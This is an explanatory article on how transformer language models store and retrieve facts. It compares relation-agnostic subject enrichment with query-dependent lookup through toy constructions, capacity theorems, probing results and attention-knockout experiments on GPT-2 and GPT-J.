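# How language models store and retrieve facts: relation-agnostic enrichment versus query-dependent retrieval

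## How a model answers a factual prompt, and two accounts of fact retrieval

Factual recall is the process by which a language model supplies a fact that its prompt does not contain. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model that learned the fact in training continues with "Apple". The answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers agree on this, but they disagree about when the model retrieves the answer and how much of the question it has processed by then.

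On one account, the model adds a set of facts about Beats Music to its internal representation of the name before it processes "is owned by", then uses the relation to select the owner from that set. On the other, the model finds the owner through a computation that takes both the name and the relation as input. Which account is right affects where to edit a trained model to correct a single fact, and which other answers the edit will change.

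### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, a) of subject, relation and attribute, here (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). Some papers call the attribute the object. A query is a prompt that gives the subject and relation and leaves the model to fill in the attribute. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) uses the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence), and by its definition a model knows that fact if it correctly predicts the missing word in "Dante was born in ___". This definition covers only the output, so two models could pass the test through quite different internal processes. A model could also pass with one wording of the prompt and fail with another.

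A query can be seen as setting two constraints on its answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) defines a set S of attributes that belong to the subject under any relation, and a set R of attributes that fit the relation for any subject. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", S includes NBA, Lakers and USA, R includes tennis, golf and football, and basketball is in both. Any recall mechanism has to combine the two constraints, and the dispute is largely about where in the model this happens.

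The triple is a simplification, because many facts change. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single answer without a year, since he played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) therefore adds a fourth element to the triple, a condition called an anchor. In most earlier experiments, researchers treated the subject and relation as enough to determine the answer.

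### From prompt to prediction

Most of the models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, like GPT-2 and its successors. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The Beats Music example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), and this section also uses that paper's notation.

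Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token, so that "Beats" stands at position 1, "Music" at position 2 and "by" at position 5. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. At layer $\ell$, the vector at position $i$ changes by addition:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, a small network inside the larger one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Sublayers only add to the stream, so what one writes at a position stays available to every later layer at that position unless a later sublayer cancels it.

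Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. Each attention sublayer contains several heads. A head $h$ computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$, which fix how strongly position $i$ draws on position $j$, and it puts the vector at $j$ through a learned linear map before adding the result at $i$:

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$$

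The inner sum stops at $i$ because a causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so no position has access to later text. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's two jobs are separable. Where it reads depends on the vectors at both the source and destination positions, whereas what it copies depends only on the source vector. A relation can therefore switch a head on or off without changing the map that the head applies to the subject.

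The MLP sublayer works on each position separately:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\, \sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. (In GPT-J, the MLP runs in parallel with attention and takes only $x_i^{\ell-1}$ as input.) After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Apple" has the highest probability.

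Two positions matter most. The last-subject position, "Music", is the earliest place where the whole name is available, since "Beats" on its own could be a verb or the start of another company's name. The final position, "by", is where the model makes its prediction. Information about Beats Music has to reach the final position, and only attention can move it there, either directly or through the words in between. The main question is whether that information is the company's identity or a partly formed version of the answer, "Apple".

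### The MLP as a memory of keys and values

If attention carries information about, the MLP sublayers are the obvious candidates for supplying it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that much of the later work adopts. Leaving out constant terms, they write the sublayer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

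Each row of the matrix $K$ is a key, a pattern that the sublayer compares with the input vector $x$ to get a number called the memory coefficient. Each row of $V$ is a value, a vector that the sublayer multiplies by the corresponding key's coefficient and adds to the residual stream. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely as the next word.

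The reading does not specify what the keys for a fact respond to, as a toy calculation shows. The calculation includes the constant terms that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps in its version of the formula, because they act as thresholds. Let $s$ and $r$ be perpendicular vectors of length one, representing "Beats Music" and "owned by", and let $f$ replace negative numbers with zero.

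- A neuron with key $s$ and constant $-0.5$ gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ when the input is $s$, and the same when the input is $s + r$. It responds to the company whatever the relation. Its value could be a sum of vectors for Apple, streaming and music.
- A neuron with key $s + r$ and constant $-1.5$ gives $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ for $s$ alone, which $f$ turns into zero. For $s + r$ it gives $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. It responds only to the company and the relation together, and its value could be the vector for Apple alone.

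Both neurons are key-value memories, so the common claim that MLPs store facts as keys and values is consistent with both accounts.

Beckmann (2026) gives a fuller idealized case in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. To complete "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head first copies the "Michael" information to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there detects that the two names occur together and then writes facts such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" into the stream. In this idealized case, each piece of information has its own neuron. Real models spread information over many neurons at once, and Beckmann notes that the stored associations then hold between directions in the vector space instead of between single neurons. The example also shows that an early MLP at the subject may both recognize the name and supply facts about it, in which case an experiment that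 disables the MLP disables both functions.

### Relation-agnostic enrichment

In its strong form, this account holds that the early and middle MLPs write everything the model has learned about the subject into the vector at the last-subject position. Chughtai and colleagues credit this idea to earlier work by Meng and colleagues and describe it as "simultaneously looking up all known facts" before the relation arrives. Later components then only select the relevant fact, and they need not store any facts themselves.

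*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an explicit design. Each subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one per relation, and each block encodes the subject's attribute for that relation. An MLP uses the relation to select the matching block and let only that block through. The MLP has a different role here than in the previous section, because it works the same way for every subject and the facts are stored in the subject's vector. In the paper's minimal model, that vector comes straight from the embedding table. In a large model, where most names span several tokens, earlier layers would have to build it.

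In the weak form, the subject's vector holds many attributes, often including the requested one, and the model draws on them, but the set may be incomplete and other components may add evidence. The best-known version is Geva and colleagues' three-stage account, in which the model enriches the subject's vector, then passes the relation to the final position, and then extracts the attribute through attention. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a closely related account canonical.

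### Query-dependent retrieval

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives the plainest statement of the rival account, using a theoretical model. In this model, an MLP stores a triple if its output is closest to the attribute's vector when its input is the sum of the subject's and relation's vectors. The subject alone doesn't retrieve any particular attribute. The MLP works like the second neuron in the toy calculation, on a larger scale.

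Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, describe a two-step variant. The model first brings the subject, say Poland, to the final position. A later MLP then applies something like a function, get_capital(x), which turns Poland into Warsaw. The relation determines which function the MLP applies, so the retrieval depends on the query even if the vector brought from the subject does not.

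A much stronger claim is that where a fact is stored depends on how the query is worded. According to the knowledge neuron thesis, a fact is stored in a small, fixed set of MLP neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue instead that for many facts, the neurons depend on the query. "Beats Music is owned by" and "The owner of Beats Music is" could then rely on different neurons for the same fact, with attention selecting among them. The weak form of query-dependent retrieval is only the claim that some of the information behind the answer enters at a component that receives both subject and relation as input.

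Only the strong forms of the two accounts exclude each other, and under the weak forms a model could well use both routes. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ask whether models enrich an entity as soon as they process it, recall the information just before the prediction, or do both redundantly. If the weak forms are right, it remains to find out how much each route contributes, for which facts and in which models.

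The enrichment account says that $a = D(E(s), r)$, where $E$ builds the bundle and $D$ selects from it, and the query-dependent account says that $a = F(s, r)$. Any function of the first form is also a function of the second, and a model's inputs and outputs cannot reveal which account is correct. The accounts differ in where the factual content lies. If $E(s)$ already contains Apple in a form that a general-purpose $D$ can pick out, the model has enriched the subject. If $E(s)$ is only a label for Beats Music, and the step from label to Apple happens once the relation is available, the retrieval depends on the query.

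One kind of attention head is hard to assign to either account. Suppose a head's linear map turns the label for Beats Music into Apple, and the head attends to the subject only when the relation concerns ownership. The head computes the same thing from the subject for every relation, but the query determines whether it contributes. Such a head is incompatible with strong enrichment, which holds that attention heads only select facts, because this one also stores a fact. It is compatible with both weak enrichment and weak query-dependent retrieval. Cases like this seem to cause a fair amount of the disagreement in the literature.

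### What the causal mask settles

When a prompt begins with the subject, part of the question can be answered without an experiment. At every layer, the vector at position $i$ depends only on the tokens up to $i$. This is true of the initial vector, which encodes one token and its position. If it is true at layer $\ell - 1$, it is also true at layer $\ell$, because attention at position $i$ draws only on positions up to $i$, whose vectors depend only on tokens up to $i$, and the MLP uses only the vector at position $i$. The claim follows by induction.

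The vector at "Music" is therefore identical in "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded in", so whatever the model writes there is necessarily relation-agnostic. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) states that, in left-to-right models generally, subject positions accumulate attributes without access to the relation on their right, and the model selects among those attributes later.

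In a subject-first prompt, the causal mask prevents the subject positions from accessing the relation words that follow. This does not guarantee that those positions accumulate attributes, because an arbitrary label for Beats Music would be just as independent of the relation. Even if the vector contains Apple, the model may not use it, since a later MLP could ignore the stored attribute and look up the owner again from the label. In the name "relation-agnostic enrichment", then, "relation-agnostic" follows from the mask, while "enrichment" is an empirical claim that needs evidence. The mask also constrains the rival account, because a lookup that uses both subject and relation can happen only at the relation words or after them.

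When the relation comes before the subject, the mask no longer prevents the query from shaping what the MLPs retrieve at the subject position. In "The capital of France is", the word "France" comes after "capital of", so the MLPs at "France" can have both parts of the query as input. However, the same weights have to serve both word orders, and a model might still write the same bundle at "France" regardless of what came before. Merullo and colleagues also put the relation first, in questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?". The prompts of Niwa and colleagues ("In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for") are mixed, with the year before the subject and the relation after it.

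Worked examples earlier in a prompt can have a similar effect. If a prompt opens with several completed sentences about ownership, the relation is available well before the model reaches "Beats Music". Niwa and colleagues choose their examples so that none shares a relation, subject or year with the query.

The argument fails for models without a causal mask. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, uses attention in both directions, as do the masked diffusion models that Guo and colleagues study, which reconstruct hidden tokens anywhere in a text. In these models, the subject's position can receive information about the relation whether the relation comes before or after the subject. A finding about the subject's representation in BERT is therefore weak evidence about GPT-2, even if the prompts look similar.

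### What each account predicts

The table below gives fairly strong versions of the two accounts' predictions for a decoder-only model and a subject-first prompt. Some of the tests distinguish the accounts better than others. Under both accounts, information about the subject must reach the final position, so blocking that link should impair the answer either way, and only the timing and content of the transferred information can distinguish them. Removing early MLPs may destroy recognition of the name along with any facts. A decoder with enough capacity might learn to map the subject's label to the attribute, and so output "Apple" from a vector that does not encode it.

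Nief and colleagues raise a more general objection to removing or replacing activations. Doing so also overwrites the results of all earlier computation held in those activations, which makes it hard to tell a component that supplies a fact from one that passes it along. They instead take a model fine-tuned on new facts and use its weights at chosen positions, with the original model's weights everywhere else.

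| Method | Relation-agnostic enrichment | Query-dependent retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention to the subject | Most harmful after the subject's MLPs have written the attribute, which itself crosses the link | Most harmful before the layers that do the lookup; only the subject's identity has to cross |
| Removing MLP outputs | Greatest loss at the last-subject position, whatever the relation | Greatest loss at the relation words or the final position |
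| Decoding the last-subject vector | Many attributes, including the wanted one | The subject's identity; the wanted attribute appears only at later positions |
| Transplanting fine-tuned weights | Sufficient at the subject | Sufficient at the final position |
| Editing weights | A change at the subject carries over to other wordings, and takes effect whenever the subject appears, with some risk to its other facts | A change fitted to one query may miss other wordings, and should leave the subject's other facts alone |

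## Small models built or trained to store facts

Both mechanisms work, at least in a transformer with one layer. Researchers have specified weights for each, proved that the resulting models answer every query correctly, and counted the parameters they need. Studying such small models cannot establish which mechanism a large language model uses, but it does provide some signs for recognizing each one in a trained model.

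Here, *lookup design* means a model whose MLP maps each subject-relation pair to an attribute. *Selection design* means a model whose subject vectors already contain the attributes, so later components only have to pick one.

### A lookup table for subject-relation pairs

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from an old idea in neural computation. To store a list of associations from inputs $x$ to outputs $f(x)$, give every input a vector $e_x$ and every output a vector $u_y$, and add up their outer products:

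$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ gives $u_{f(x)}$, plus noise from every other association whose input vector overlaps with $e_x$. Perpendicular input vectors would remove the noise, but at most $d$ vectors can be perpendicular to one another in $d$ dimensions. Nichani and colleagues instead draw the vectors at random. In a high-dimensional space, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the right output still scores highest, and the $d^2$ entries of $W$ can hold close to $d^2$ associations. The capacity of an MLP with $m$ hidden neurons is likewise nearly proportional to its $2md$ weights.

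Their factual task places a subject $s$ and a relation $r$ among noise tokens, and the model has to output the attribute $a$ at the end. In their construction, attention heads attend to these two tokens and write $\phi(s) + \phi(r)$ at the final position, where $\phi$ gives each token's fixed random vector. The MLP then maps this sum to $\phi(a)$. Storing all $NR$ facts for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations requires $md$ to be at least $NR$, up to logarithmic factors. This is query-dependent retrieval in which the subject's vector is an arbitrary label.

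Nichani and colleagues also give a version with no MLP, in which the attention heads store the facts. One head turns the subject into the sum of the vectors for all its attributes, and another turns the relation into the sum of the vectors for all attributes that fit it. Only the requested attribute gets a contribution from both heads. The model's weights thus encode the two sets of attributes that Chughtai and colleagues define. The head that reads the subject retrieves the same sum for every relation, as the enrichment account describes, but unlike in that account, the head stores the facts itself and writes the sum at the final position.

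The version without an MLP assumes that no two relations share an attribute, which is true of presidents and capitals because no president is also a capital. Suppose Ana was born in Paris and works in Rome. Both cities are among Ana's attributes, and both are places where people work, so adding the two sets to find where she works would produce a tie between Paris and Rome.

To test the theory, Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer models of many shapes on random facts. The number of facts a model could store with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total parameters. Attention and MLP weights were interchangeable as long as attention kept enough capacity to find the subject and relation, so these models did not have to store the facts in the MLP.

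### Six facts in a lookup table

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* contains a lookup MLP simple enough to work through by hand. Every token has a vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and each neuron squares its input. Take three people and two relations:

| | born in | works in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Paris | Rome |
| Ben | Rome | Oslo |
| Cleo | Oslo | Paris |

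Each of the six facts has its own neuron. Its key is the subject's vector plus the relation's vector, and its value is the attribute's vector. For the query "Ana works in", the MLP receives $\phi(\text{Ana}) + \phi(\text{works in})$, and the neurons respond as follows.

| Neuron | Match with the input | Squared | Adds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, works in | 2 | 4 | Rome |
| Ana, born in | 1 | 1 | Paris |
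| Cleo, works in | 1 | 1 | Paris |
| Ben, works in | 1 | 1 | Oslo |
| Ben, born in | 0 | 0 | Rome |
| Cleo, born in | 0 | 0 | Oslo |

Rome scores highest with 4, followed by Paris with 2 and Oslo with 1. Squaring has the same effect as the threshold in the previous section's toy calculation. It makes a neuron that matches both parts of the query outweigh two neurons that each match one part.

The full construction has three neurons for every combination of subject and attribute, including combinations that no relation links. That is about 50 million neurons for 4,096 subjects and as many attributes. Some of them recover a missing subject or relation from the rest of the triple. The neurons it adds to those in the example don't change which answer scores highest there. With the random, slightly overlapping vectors of Nichani and colleagues, the number of parameters falls to roughly the number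 of facts.

### The same facts in the subjects' vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues store the facts in the subjects' vectors instead. Give each city a short code of plus and minus ones: Paris is $(1, 1)$, Rome is $(1, -1)$ and Oslo is $(-1, 1)$. A person's vector consists of the code for the birthplace, the code for the workplace and a slot that stays empty until the relation arrives:

$$\text{Ana} = (1, 1 \mid 1, -1 \mid 0), \quad \text{Ben} = (1, -1 \mid -1, 1 \mid 0), \quad \text{Cleo} = (-1, 1 \mid 1, 1 \mid 0)$$

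The vector for a relation is zero except in the last slot, which holds 1 for "born in" and 2 for "works in". Attention adds the subject and relation vectors, so "Ana works in" becomes $(1, 1 \mid 1, -1 \mid 2)$.

The MLP now has to keep the second block and delete the first. For block $\ell$ and relation number $j$, it computes a penalty $f = 2|j - \ell|$, which is zero for the requested block and at least 2 for every other. It then replaces each number $v$ in the block by

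$$[v - f]_+ - [-v - f]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. If $f = 0$, the result is $v$ itself. If $f$ is 2 or more, both brackets contain negative numbers, because $v$ is only ever 1 or $-1$, and the result is zero. The birthplace block vanishes and the workplace block comes out as $(1, -1)$, the code for Rome.

None of the weights in this MLP depend on the facts, so if Ana takes a job in Oslo, only two numbers in her vector change. In the lookup design, the same update changes the value of a neuron in the MLP.

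Theorem 4.1 of the paper states the general result. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, a one-layer transformer can answer every query with vectors of dimension

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width is proportional to $R \log N$. The logarithm is to base 2. The proof needs $N$ codes that are easy to tell apart, and it shows that random strings of $6 \log_2 N$ plus and minus ones can provide them: some such set exists in which no two codes overlap by more than three quarters of a code's overlap with itself. Each subject's vector then has $R$ blocks of this length, and the last slot holds the relation number. With 4,096 subjects, $\log_2 N$ is 12, so 16 relations take 1,153 dimensions.

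In a second version of the theorem, the model has no MLP, and attention makes the selection instead. The model has one attention head per relation, and each head copies its own block when its relation appears in the query. This is close to the last step of Geva and colleagues' three-stage account.

### What each design costs

In the selection design, the table of subject vectors holds about $6NR \log_2 N$ numbers, because every subject needs its own vector. The formula for $d$ can make the design look much smaller than it is, since the dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects.

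The most parameter-efficient construction of the lookup design that allows a close comparison comes from *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). Part of the MLP maps each key to a short code, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values, and a final linear layer expands the code into the output vector. If the output vectors are reasonably well spread out, the parameter count is proportional to the number of keys times this logarithm, which matches the theoretical minimum. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate that treating each of the $NR$ subject-relation pairs as a key would take on the order of $NR \log N$ parameters.

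The two designs therefore need similar total storage. The selection design moves the facts from the MLP weights into the embeddings, but it couldn't use much less space, because random facts have no pattern to exploit. It does reduce computation, because the model reads only one row of the embedding table for each token, whereas it uses every weight of an ordinary MLP at every position.

Lookup is also harder inside a transformer, because attention picks up a little of the surrounding text and so never delivers exactly the key that the MLP was built for. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, put MLPs into transformers and found that even when an MLP stored all the facts, the transformer could use them reliably only if the right answer scored clearly higher than the alternatives. Dugan and colleagues had earlier found a similar trade-off, in which MLPs that stored more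 facts were harder for the transformer to use.

The lookup design is better suited to chained questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer in a single pass by selection alone, the subject's vector would need a block for every chain of $k$ relations, or $R^k$ blocks. With 16 relations and two steps, that is 256 blocks instead of 16. A model with a lookup MLP in each of $k$ layers can resolve one step per layer and keep its vectors short, but each MLP needs a width on the order of $NR$. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a lower bound that makes some tradeoff of this kind between vector size and weights unavoidable. A model that can write down the intermediate answer avoids the problem, because writing the name adds that name's vector, with its attributes, to the computation.

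### What training produces

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations. Each relation matched every subject with a different attribute from a shared pool of 4,096. As a control, they repeated the training with the subjects' input vectors frozen at random values, so the models had to store the facts in their remaining weights, as the lookup design does.

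With learned vectors, the models memorized everything for every number of relations tested once $d$ reached 128. With frozen vectors, memorizing 16 relations took 512 dimensions. The MLP's hidden layer was four times as wide as $d$, so the MLP had about 131,000 weights at $d = 128$ and 2.1 million at $d = 512$. Training evidently works with far fewer dimensions than the theorem's 1,153.

A second experiment kept the number of relations at 8 and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With learned vectors, the smallest sufficient dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem predicts. With frozen vectors and an MLP of fixed width, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects. When the MLP widened with $d$, it grew roughly with the square root of the number of subjects. This is what one would expect if the number of MLP weights, then proportional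 to $d^2$, must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

Three tests then examined how the trained models had stored the facts.

- **Linear readout.** For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from subject vectors to attribute vectors on some of the subjects and tested it on the rest. Because the facts are random, no general pattern helps with an unseen subject, and the map can succeed only if the vectors encode attributes in the same way for all subjects. It was almost perfectly accurate in models with enough capacity, and at chance on frozen subject vectors.
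- **Swapping one attribute.** They used these maps to compute the smallest change to a subject's representation that would replace its attribute for one relation. The model's answer for that relation usually followed the change, while its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same.
- **New facts for an old MLP.** They froze the trained model, drew an entirely new set of random facts and used the maps to compute subject vectors that encoded them. The frozen MLP answered queries about the new facts with substantial accuracy and no further training.

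The last test is the strongest evidence that training produced the selection design, because an MLP that stored the original facts could not answer questions about the new ones. The control models failed this test, but their failure adds little evidence because the new vectors come from the linear maps, and with frozen vectors those maps had nothing useful to capture.

It is less clear how far this preference for structured vectors extends. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, report that models develop structured vectors even when they have enough capacity to store each association separately. Reddy and Manohar (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained transformers on networks of related items arranged in chains, cycles, stars and regular graphs. The transformers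 memorized the relations perfectly, but their embeddings did not systematically preserve the distances or neighborhoods in the network. Structure appeared only when the task and the shape of the network left few equivalent ways to memorize the relations. A vector could hold a subject's attributes in readable form without placing related subjects close together, so the two sets of findings do not flatly contradict Ravfogel and colleagues or each other. They do make it risky to assume that any transformer that has memorized its facts uses the selection design.

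### Errors in models that are too small

If a model uses the selection design but its vectors are too short, the blocks for different relations have to share dimensions, and the MLP can no longer separate them cleanly. The model should then often give an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as Ana's birthplace when the query asks for her workplace.

Ravfogel and colleagues classified every error in models with 16 relations and too few dimensions. At 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, 78–84% of the errors were one of the subject's other attributes, compared with 0.37% for random wrong answers. A few percent more were attributes of a similar subject or attributes similar to the right one. The 48-dimensional model answered 59% of queries correctly. It gave the right attribute 36% of the probability and the subject's 15 other attributes a combined 34%. When the model was wrong,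 the right attribute typically ranked third out of 4,096.

A model with frozen vectors gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation in 39% of its errors, compared with 84% for a model with learned vectors and about the same overall accuracy. Even 39% is about a hundred times the chance rate. The worked example suggests a reason. In the lookup table, Paris came second for "Ana works in" partly because the neuron for Ana's birthplace responded to her name. A lookup that matches on part of the query will also tend to confuse a subject's attributes, so individual errors of this kind are weak evidence of which design a model uses.

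Nichani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with far more subjects than relations, training passes through a stage in which the output depends only on the relation, not on the subject. Given a prompt for the capital of France, a model at that stage would output the capital of a random country.

### Replacing the MLP instead of the vectors

Dugan and colleagues in effect reversed the frozen-MLP test by replacing the MLP and keeping the rest of the transformer. They first trained an MLP to store a set of facts, froze it inside a one-layer transformer and trained the remaining weights on synthetic sentences about books and their authors. They then swapped in another MLP that stored different facts. The transformer gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on other words rose by only about 3%.

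Swapping the MLP also works for editing facts. In the follow-up, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the stored facts and used a single combined score to measure whether the changed facts were right, whether the others stayed right, and whether the changes carried over to other wordings. The swap scored 0.999 out of 1. AlphaEdit, which adjusts the existing weights, scored 0.550 on the same small model.

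These results show that an MLP can hold facts in a form that the rest of a transformer can use and that an editor can replace. They are weak evidence about where a model would otherwise store facts, because the researchers arranged for the MLP to hold them. To make their constructed MLPs usable in a more abstract recall task, Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections and fixed two of the attention matrices so that they copied their input. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a blog post on the same work, explains that these changes forced information through the MLP and kept attention from becoming a second store.

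The book task also has only one relation, from a book to its author. Looking up the author from the title alone is therefore equivalent to looking it up from the title and the relation, so the swap cannot distinguish relation-agnostic enrichment from query-dependent retrieval.

### From small models to pretrained ones

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for readable attributes in five pretrained models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Earlier work had decoded many relations from subject vectors with linear maps. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted such a map from the subject's vector to the output layer's direction for the first token of the answer, then tested it on subjects not used in the fitting.

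The facts concerned people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right token comes first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, the average over the five models ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. On T-REx, a benchmark that aligns Wikipedia text with a database of facts, similar probes of three of the models put the right token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

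The paper notes that its results for the pretrained models are correlational. The probes show that the attribute can be read, but not that the model uses it. In the small models, changing the encoded attribute changed the answer.

Two details of the set-up weaken the evidence further. Real facts are not random, so a name alone can suggest a nationality or a language. For people, the probes already scored 0.44 on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is a better measure of what the layers add. Some prompts also put part of the relation before the subject. Four of the five templates for a person's century of birth do this, including "The century in which {subj} was born is the". The causal mask then no longer guarantees that the subject's vector is independent of the question.

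The small models differ most from real ones in how the attributes get into the subject's vector. In the selection design, training can store them directly in the subject's row of the embedding table. A name of several tokens, such as "Beats Music", has no row of its own, so earlier layers would have to add the attributes, most likely with their MLPs.

That step is itself a lookup, with the subject alone as the key. The MLP weights would have to hold the information that the embedding table held before, so the MLPs could no longer be as small as in the theorem. For names of several tokens, both accounts can therefore require large fact-storing MLPs, but they differ in what those MLPs use as the key.

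## Blocking attention and removing sublayers in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Unlike with a small model built for the purpose, researchers don't know in advance where a pretrained model stores facts. One way to find out is to disable part of the model and measure what gets worse. Geva and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-2 (the version with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They based their three-stage account of factual recall on these experiments.

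The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues had built for studying model edits. The experiments used only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. A completion counted as correct if the model predicted the first token of the answer, such as "Wash" for Washington.

### Blocking attention to the subject

An attention head first computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ that position $i$ can draw on. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

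$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Attention knockout sets the attention scores between position $i$ and chosen positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and no information passes directly from them to position $i$. Geva and colleagues blocked links into the final position in every head across a window of neighboring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They moved the window through the model and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed at each placement.

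Blocking attention to the subject positions in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to all the other positions before the final one, which Geva and colleagues treat as the relation, cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. In both models, the final position therefore receives the information it needs from the relation words before it receives what it needs from the subject. Blocking the relation words in GPT-2 one layer at a time had no clear effect, so their contribution probably arrives over several layers.

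The last token of the subject matters most for the prediction. When Geva and colleagues left only one subject position open to attention in GPT-2, the model usually kept its prediction if that position was the last one. If it was an earlier one, the answer typically lost 50–100% of its probability.

The timing fits the enrichment account fairly well, because the subject's information reaches the last position late, after many MLPs could have added facts to it. But the timing would look much the same if the subject's position held only a label for Beats Music and a late attention head turned that label into "Apple" while copying it. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to a different kind of model, notes that the method identifies critical links without revealing what information passes through them.

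Information can also bypass a blocked link through other tokens. The word "owned" can attend to "Music" in an early layer, and the final position can then attend to "owned". *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes such relay tokens in models that answer questions about images. There, blocking direct attention from the answer to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, a drop the paper interprets as the contribution of the direct link alone. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at a time to reduce this leakage. Blocking every indirect path would require intervening in all layers at once, as *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) points out, and the result would no longer show which layer mattered.

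### The special role of the first token

Removing some attention weights also increases the others. Suppose a head at "by" gives "Beats" a weight of 0.5, "Music" 0.2, and "is", "owned" and "by" 0.1 each. Blocking the two subject tokens raises the other three weights to one third each, so the head copies over three times as much from those tokens. Part of the damage may come from this increase rather than from the missing subject.

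The problem is worst at the start of the prompt, because GPT-2 gives the first position a great deal of attention whatever word is there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in the smallest GPT-2. Averaged over layers 4–11, tokens in the second half of a text gave about 56% of their attention to the first position. At that level, blocking the first position multiplies every other weight by $1/0.44$, or about 2.3. Deleting the first token's embedding made almost no difference to this attention, but replacing its position signal nearly eliminated it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also ties the effect to the first position's embedding in the larger GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used.

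In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject includes the first position, so blocking attention to the subject also blocks attention to that position. Geva and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without ever blocking the first position. The largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation words in layers 5–20 fell from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks remained in the same order. The 40% figure is probably the better estimate of the subject's own contribution.

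The first position also complicates Geva and colleagues' test of word order. They separated prompts that begin with the subject from those where it comes later. Subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking the relation words did more damage when they came first, and the damage spread across nearly all layers, which Geva and colleagues attribute to the first position.

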